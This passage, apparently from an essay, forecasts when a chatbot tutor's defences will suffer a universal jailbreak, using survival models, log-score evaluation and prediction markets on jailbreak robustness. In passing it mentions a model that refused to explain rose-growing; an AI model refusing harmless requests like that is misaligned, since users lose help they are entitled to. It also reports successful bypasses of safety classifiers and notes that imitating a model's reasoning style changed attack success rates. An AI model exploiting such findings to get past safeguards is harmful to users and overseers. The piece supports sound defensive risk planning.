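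Suppose that somebody reports a universal jailbreak after three weeks and the reviewers confirm it. The formula now contains 5,200 hours and the shape rises from 1 to 2:

S(h) = (5,200/(5,200 + h))²

where h counts hours from the repair. Just before the report, the median further time was 5.2 weeks. It is now 2.2 weeks, with a 90% chance of another universal jailbreak within 11 weeks. With shape 2 the mean is finite, at 5.2 weeks, but it is still more than twice the median.

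This update assumes that the repaired defence is about as strong as the old one. If the fix stops a whole family of methods, the forecast is too pessimistic. If the company replaces the classifier, the hours spent testing the old one no longer apply. The forecaster would then have to return to 500 hours, which gives a median of three and a half days at the same level of attack, and add only the hours spent testing the replacement.

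### Scoring the forecast

A single forecast with such a wide range can hardly be wrong, so a forecaster's skill can be judged only over many questions. A good measure is the log score, the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Scores closer to zero are better, and in the long run forecasters get their best average score by stating the probabilities they actually believe.

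If the defence is bypassed during week k, the score is ln(S(k−1) − S(k)). If it is still unbroken at scoring, after t weeks, the observation is censored and the score is ln S(t). The final score replaces this censored score once the question resolves.

The table compares the tutor's forecast, at 1,000 hours a week, with one from a forecaster who has the same median but claims to know the rate exactly.

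| Outcome | Tutor's forecast | Known constant rate |
|---|---|---|
| Bypass in week 2 | −1.81 | −1.62 |
| Bypass in week 10 | −4.13 | −4.14 |
| Still unbroken after 10 weeks | −1.71 | −3.15 |
| Still unbroken after 20 weeks | −2.31 | −6.30 |

The confident forecaster does slightly better if the defence fails early and much worse if it lasts. Leaving open questions out of the average would hide most of that difference and reward forecasters who always predict a quick failure. Everyone also has to use the same intervals, because a bypass is always less likely on one particular day than over the whole week.

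Ten scores may not be independent evidence. If one method breaks five similar chatbots in the same week, a forecaster who expected early failures was right about one event, so the average should not count it as five.

### The record of real forecasts

Few people have made public forecasts of this kind. The closest are on Manifold, a prediction market where people bet play money and the price serves as a probability. None of the three described here is about how long a named system's defence will last.

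The largest of the three markets, Manifold's *Will 'jailbreaks' in large language models be solved in principle* (2024), began with a prediction by the researcher known as Davidad, of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, that jailbreaks would be solved by the end of 2024. He cited a new training method, Circuit Breakers. By mid-December, the market's 95 traders put the chance at 4%. They were right about the state of the technology, since in 2025 attackers beat both the classifiers in Anthropic's demo and Circuit Breakers.

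That market's wording was much weaker than its price. It would resolve "yes" if, in the creator's subjective judgement, three experts had declared the problem solved. The creator and Davidad were both on the list of suitable experts and both held bets on "yes", while another person on the list decided not to bet because of the conflict of interest. Traders also had to clarify that a uselessly cautious model wouldn't count, after someone pointed out that one robust-looking family of models refused to explain how to grow roses. One commenter said that the person who broke those models within 24 hours of release had already had access for weeks. The tutor's rules settle all these matters in advance except early access, and the company should count those hours as testing.

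A second market, *Open-weight SOTA AI system that can reliably withstand jailbreaking*, lets people bet on when a leading open-weight model will resist attack about as well as ordinary software does. In 2025 the price implied a 22% chance by January 2026 and 51% by January 2027. The 51% now looks far too high. When FAR.AI tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro in May 2026, low-skill attackers succeeded 98% to 100% of the time in every area, according to *Security Stress Test*. But only seven people had traded, so the price is weak evidence of what informed forecasters believed.

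The third, Manifold's *Will any LLM released by EOY 2025 be dangerously ASL-3*, resolved "yes" on 23 May 2025, but it was about a model's capabilities. The question was whether a model would reach the level at which Anthropic considers that it substantially increases the risk of catastrophic misuse.

Forecasts about AI in general suggest that people will be too confident about defences as well. Nicholas Carlini, who broke many of the image-classifier defences, asked readers for 30 forecasts about 2027 and 2030. For half of these, readers gave a range that they were 90% sure would contain the answer. On a question about programming contests, the ranges were so narrow and so far apart that at most half could turn out right (Carlini, 2025). He found the same overconfidence throughout the survey.

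### Whether to forecast at all

Some security researchers would object that the tutor's forecast gives false precision to a guess. Attackers choose their methods in response to the defence, so one new idea can change the bypass rate overnight. Willison describes experiments by Charles Ye, Jasmine Cui and Dylan Hadfield-Menell on text that imitates a model's private reasoning. Rewording the text to remove that style, with almost no change in meaning, cut the average success rate of attacks from 61% to 10%. An attacker who discovers such a style could raise the success rate by as much, and nobody could predict the discovery from the 1,700 hours without a bypass that came before it.

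The public record contains only one universal jailbreak with a reliable date and a count of hours, so nobody can check whether a gamma distribution with shape 1 fits. The forecast can also affect the result. A prominent claim that the tutor has a 10% chance of lasting a year may attract people who want to break it, and a real-money prediction market would pay them to do so.

These objections rule out a confident date. They also justify a wide range, a new forecast after any major change to the defence, and some doubt about the mathematics. But the company still needs an estimate, because its decision whether to release the tutor depends on how likely an early bypass is.

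Suppose four weeks of operation are worth £800,000 to the company, and a universal jailbreak in that time would cost it and others £1 million. Release is worthwhile if the chance of a jailbreak is below 80%. That chance is about 60% in the forecast that allows for all three crowd sizes, so the company would go ahead. If the damage would be £10 million, the chance would have to be below 8%, and the company should hold the tutor back or remove the chemistry. A company that releases it anyway is acting as if the chance were below 8%, even if nobody there has estimated it.

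In *You should forecast the future of AI* (2024), Carlini complained that people with confident views about AI tend to express them too vaguely for anyone to refute. "Our safeguards are strong" is also too vague to refute, whereas a forecast of 2.2 weeks with a stated range can score badly if the defence fails much earlier or later.

Clymer and colleagues admit that their risk model is a toy with highly uncertain parameters, but they think an uncertain model is generally more helpful than none. That seems right for the tutor, as long as the company checks how its decision changes across the range of estimates. If the damage were £1 million, the company would release the tutor if it expected 100 or 1,000 hours of attack a week, but not if it expected 10,000. The chance of a universal jailbreak within four weeks is 15%, 65% and 95% respectively. The company could therefore start with a few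 thousand invited users and measure how many hours they spend attacking the tutor before opening it to everyone.
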